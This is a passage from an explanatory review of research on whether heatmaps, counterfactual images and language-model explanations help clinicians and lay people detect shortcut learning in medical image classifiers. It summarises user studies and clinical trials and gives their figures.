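Methods that label the feature instead of the region can handle a drain inside the lung. Group-DRO requires only labels for which patients have a drain, and correcting the activations requires only examples with and without one. But the network may represent the drain and the disease in overlapping directions, in which case removing the drain's direction also damages the representation of the disease. Pahde and colleagues call this collateral damage and give the example of melanoma, where the colours of a suspicious mole may be entangled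 with natural differences in skin tone.

To test any of these corrections for drains, researchers need X-rays of untreated patients with a pneumothorax and of patients whose lung has re-expanded while the drain is still in place. If there are too few of these X-rays, researchers can edit images to remove the pneumothorax and keep the drain, as Pérez-García and colleagues did. A classifier that has learned to recognize the disease should change its diagnosis after that edit, regardless of which area its heatmap highlights.

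## Whether explanations help people notice shortcuts

Most of these corrections require someone to notice the shortcut first. Explanations are supposed to help with that, but many studies of people using them measure reliance or satisfaction instead. For example, a classifier might diagnose pneumothorax by detecting chest drains. An evaluator who sees its heatmaps and advises a hospital not to use it has detected a faulty model. A doctor who overrules it when it misses an untreated pneumothorax, and accepts its correct answers for other patients, is relying on it appropriately in individual cases. A doctor who finds the heatmaps clear and helpful is satisfied with the explanation, but may never notice the fault.

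### Would you deploy this model?

Adebayo and colleagues, who found that heatmaps of X-rays can colour a tag the network ignores, also tested detection directly. They asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend for deployment) to 5 (definitely would). Some of the classifiers were normal and others relied on a planted mark. A random group of participants heard beforehand that such marks were possible. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, concept scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

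| Explanation | Normal model, unwarned | Normal model, warned | Reliant model, unwarned | Reliant model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants who saw any of the explanations rated the reliant model lower than those who saw none, but their rating of 3 was not a rejection. In the team's statistical analysis, only the warned group with concept scores conclusively rejected the reliant model. The warning alone did not help, since warned participants without an explanation rated the reliant model higher than the normal one.

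Even the result for concept scores may not show better detection. The warning lowered the median by one point for both models, so the gap between them stayed at one point, the same as with heatmaps. The warning may have made participants more suspicious in general without helping them tell the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether it did.

The participants were not clinicians. About a quarter were machine learning researchers or practitioners, and another quarter had no familiarity with machine learning. The task also differs from medicine, because anyone can see that a tag has nothing to do with a dog's breed. A radiologist knows that a hospital token isn't evidence of disease, but may not know whether a faint texture in the lung is.

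A newer experiment, also outside medicine, examined whether explanations can hide a model's faults. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) varied the amount of distracting detail in a biased model's explanations and found that such detail increased unjustified support for the model.

### Clinicians and a model with a known shortcut

There appears to be no study from 2025 or 2026 in which radiologists or dermatologists judged a classifier known to use a shortcut. The closest is an older randomised trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023). Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether the cause was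 pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

Each clinician was meant to see three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a biased one. The trial's registry entry, reproduced on the website Syfrah, lists the biases. One model always gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. A third always reported COPD when the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. About half of the clinicians also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap for any diagnosis the model scored above 50 out of 100. Nobody told the clinicians which kind of model they were seeing, so they were in the same position as the unwarned participants in the dog-breed study.

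Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The predictions changed it by the following numbers of percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps therefore recovered about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps could have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it.

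*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith of the University of Michigan, reports that the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. To use this clue, a clinician would have to realise that the highlighted area was bone, that the model was using bone density as a proxy for age, and that it was treating age as a sign of pneumonia. Ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a coarse patch over bone can look like a patch over lung.

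Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the trial's conclusion that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models". But the trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy, not whether clinicians recognised the bias. A clinician might have found a heatmap odd and still been swayed by the score beside it. Clinicians also saw only three biased cases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern involving age or weight. The trial is strong evidence that heatmaps don't reliably protect individual diagnoses, but only indirect evidence about whether they help clinicians detect bias.

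No comparable trial has tested counterfactual images. The two dermatologists in the 2023 skin cancer audit noticed suspicious features such as a pink tint, but the audit had no comparison group that used heatmaps. *MiMICRI* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that lets experts edit the images themselves. The user replaces part of the heart in one patient's MRI scan with the same part from another patient's scan, then checks whether the classifier's output changes. Two medical experts found this helpful for comparing the classifier with medical knowledge, but they worried that the recombined hearts were implausible because the parts of a heart depend on one another.

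### When the AI is wrong about one patient

People can rely too much on a model even if it uses no shortcut. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, some saw similar images with the predicted diagnosis, and others read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

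The members of the public had to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs, and the AI was right about exactly ten of them. Its help raised their average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Explanation | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
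| Language model | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The language model's explanations led people to follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, the explanations lowered accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did. They gave the best accuracy across all images only because the AI was usually right. If the AI were right half the time, like the invented marker classifier at its new hospital, and people reacted the same way, the language model's explanations would lower accuracy by 3.9 points and the prediction alone would lower it by 3.0.

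Part of the problem is that GPT-4V is separate from the classifier and writes reasons for whatever the classifier has predicted. When the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, GPT-4V gave as the reason that the two halves of the mole did not match. It would presumably have given an equally sensible reason if the classifier had relied on a ruler in the image. Members of the public also trusted the language model's explanations more than the heatmaps or similar images when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

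The physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of 34 skin conditions. Their first answer was correct 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI raised this by 21.5 points. The prediction alone helped most (25.8 points) and the language model least (17.7), although this difference was not significant. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that medical expertise made them resilient to the AI's errors.

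That interpretation is doubtful, because people who are nearly always wrong without help have little accuracy to lose. The team's measure of deference has the same weakness. The team counted participants as deferential if they gave no correct answer in the cases where the AI was wrong. With two such cases, a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have a 78% chance (0.885²) of missing both and being counted as deferential. The team also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, so expertise may well offer some protection.

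Wrong AI suggestions also misled radiologists, whose initial accuracy was much higher. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

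The order of decisions may also matter. Xu and colleagues report worse outcomes in both groups when participants saw a wrong AI suggestion before making their own diagnosis, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

Explanations can improve specialists' accuracy, though the gains are small. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 skin images. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, was 2.8 percentage points higher with detailed explanations than with AI alone. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a brain MRI study in which 35 neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase was not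 significant.

### Counterfactual images compared with heatmaps

The same review calls the user study in *GANterfactual* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2022) the most rigorous it found. The study randomly assigned 118 people to three groups, each shown a different kind of explanation of a pneumonia classifier: counterfactual X-rays, image regions selected by LIME, or heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a network's output back through its layers to the pixels. Only eight participants had experience in healthcare.

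Participants looked at 12 X-rays, half of which the classifier had misdiagnosed. A slider blended each X-ray into its counterfactual or its heatmap. Participants predicted the classifier's decision for each image, described what they thought it based its decisions on, and filled in questionnaires. The table gives the advantage of counterfactual images as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations.

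| Outcome | Compared with LRP | Compared with LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the classifier's decision | 1.47 | 1.55 |
| Describing what it paid attention to | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Confidence in detecting pneumonia in future | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the AI | 0.58 | not significant |

The advantage is largest for predicting the classifier's decision, but that task favours counterfactual images. The generator changes an X-ray towards the opposite diagnosis, and it flipped the classifier's decision for about 95% of test images. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the classifier has almost certainly decided on pneumonia. A participant could work this out without knowing which features the classifier uses, and the heatmaps contained no such clue.

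The scores for the descriptions have a more serious problem. Mertes and colleagues gave full marks for mentioning lung opacity, because opacity defined the pneumonia images in the training data, but they did not test whether the classifier had learned a spurious correlate instead. Some participants with heatmaps earned no points for writing that the AI seemed to look at the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. If the classifier was using something there, these participants had correctly noticed a shortcut. A planted artefact would have shown which group understood the classifier better.

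Participants who saw LIME explanations trusted the AI about as much as those who saw counterfactual images, although they were much worse at predicting its decisions. Mertes and colleagues suggest that this trust may not have been justified.

### Satisfied users

Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave their best ratings to a box around the abnormality together with a written report. But across all the types of explanation, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

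A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that a heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". The experiments with planted marks showed that such confidence can be misplaced. But explanations do not always increase trust. Of seven medical imaging studies in the review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, four found an increase, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive.

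Distrusting a classifier does not show that a reader has noticed a shortcut either. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists assessed a classifier for a muscle disease. They complained that its heatmaps were too broad and often highlighted the wrong places. Five did not trust the model at all, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but a classifier that relies on disease evidence can also produce a poor heatmap.
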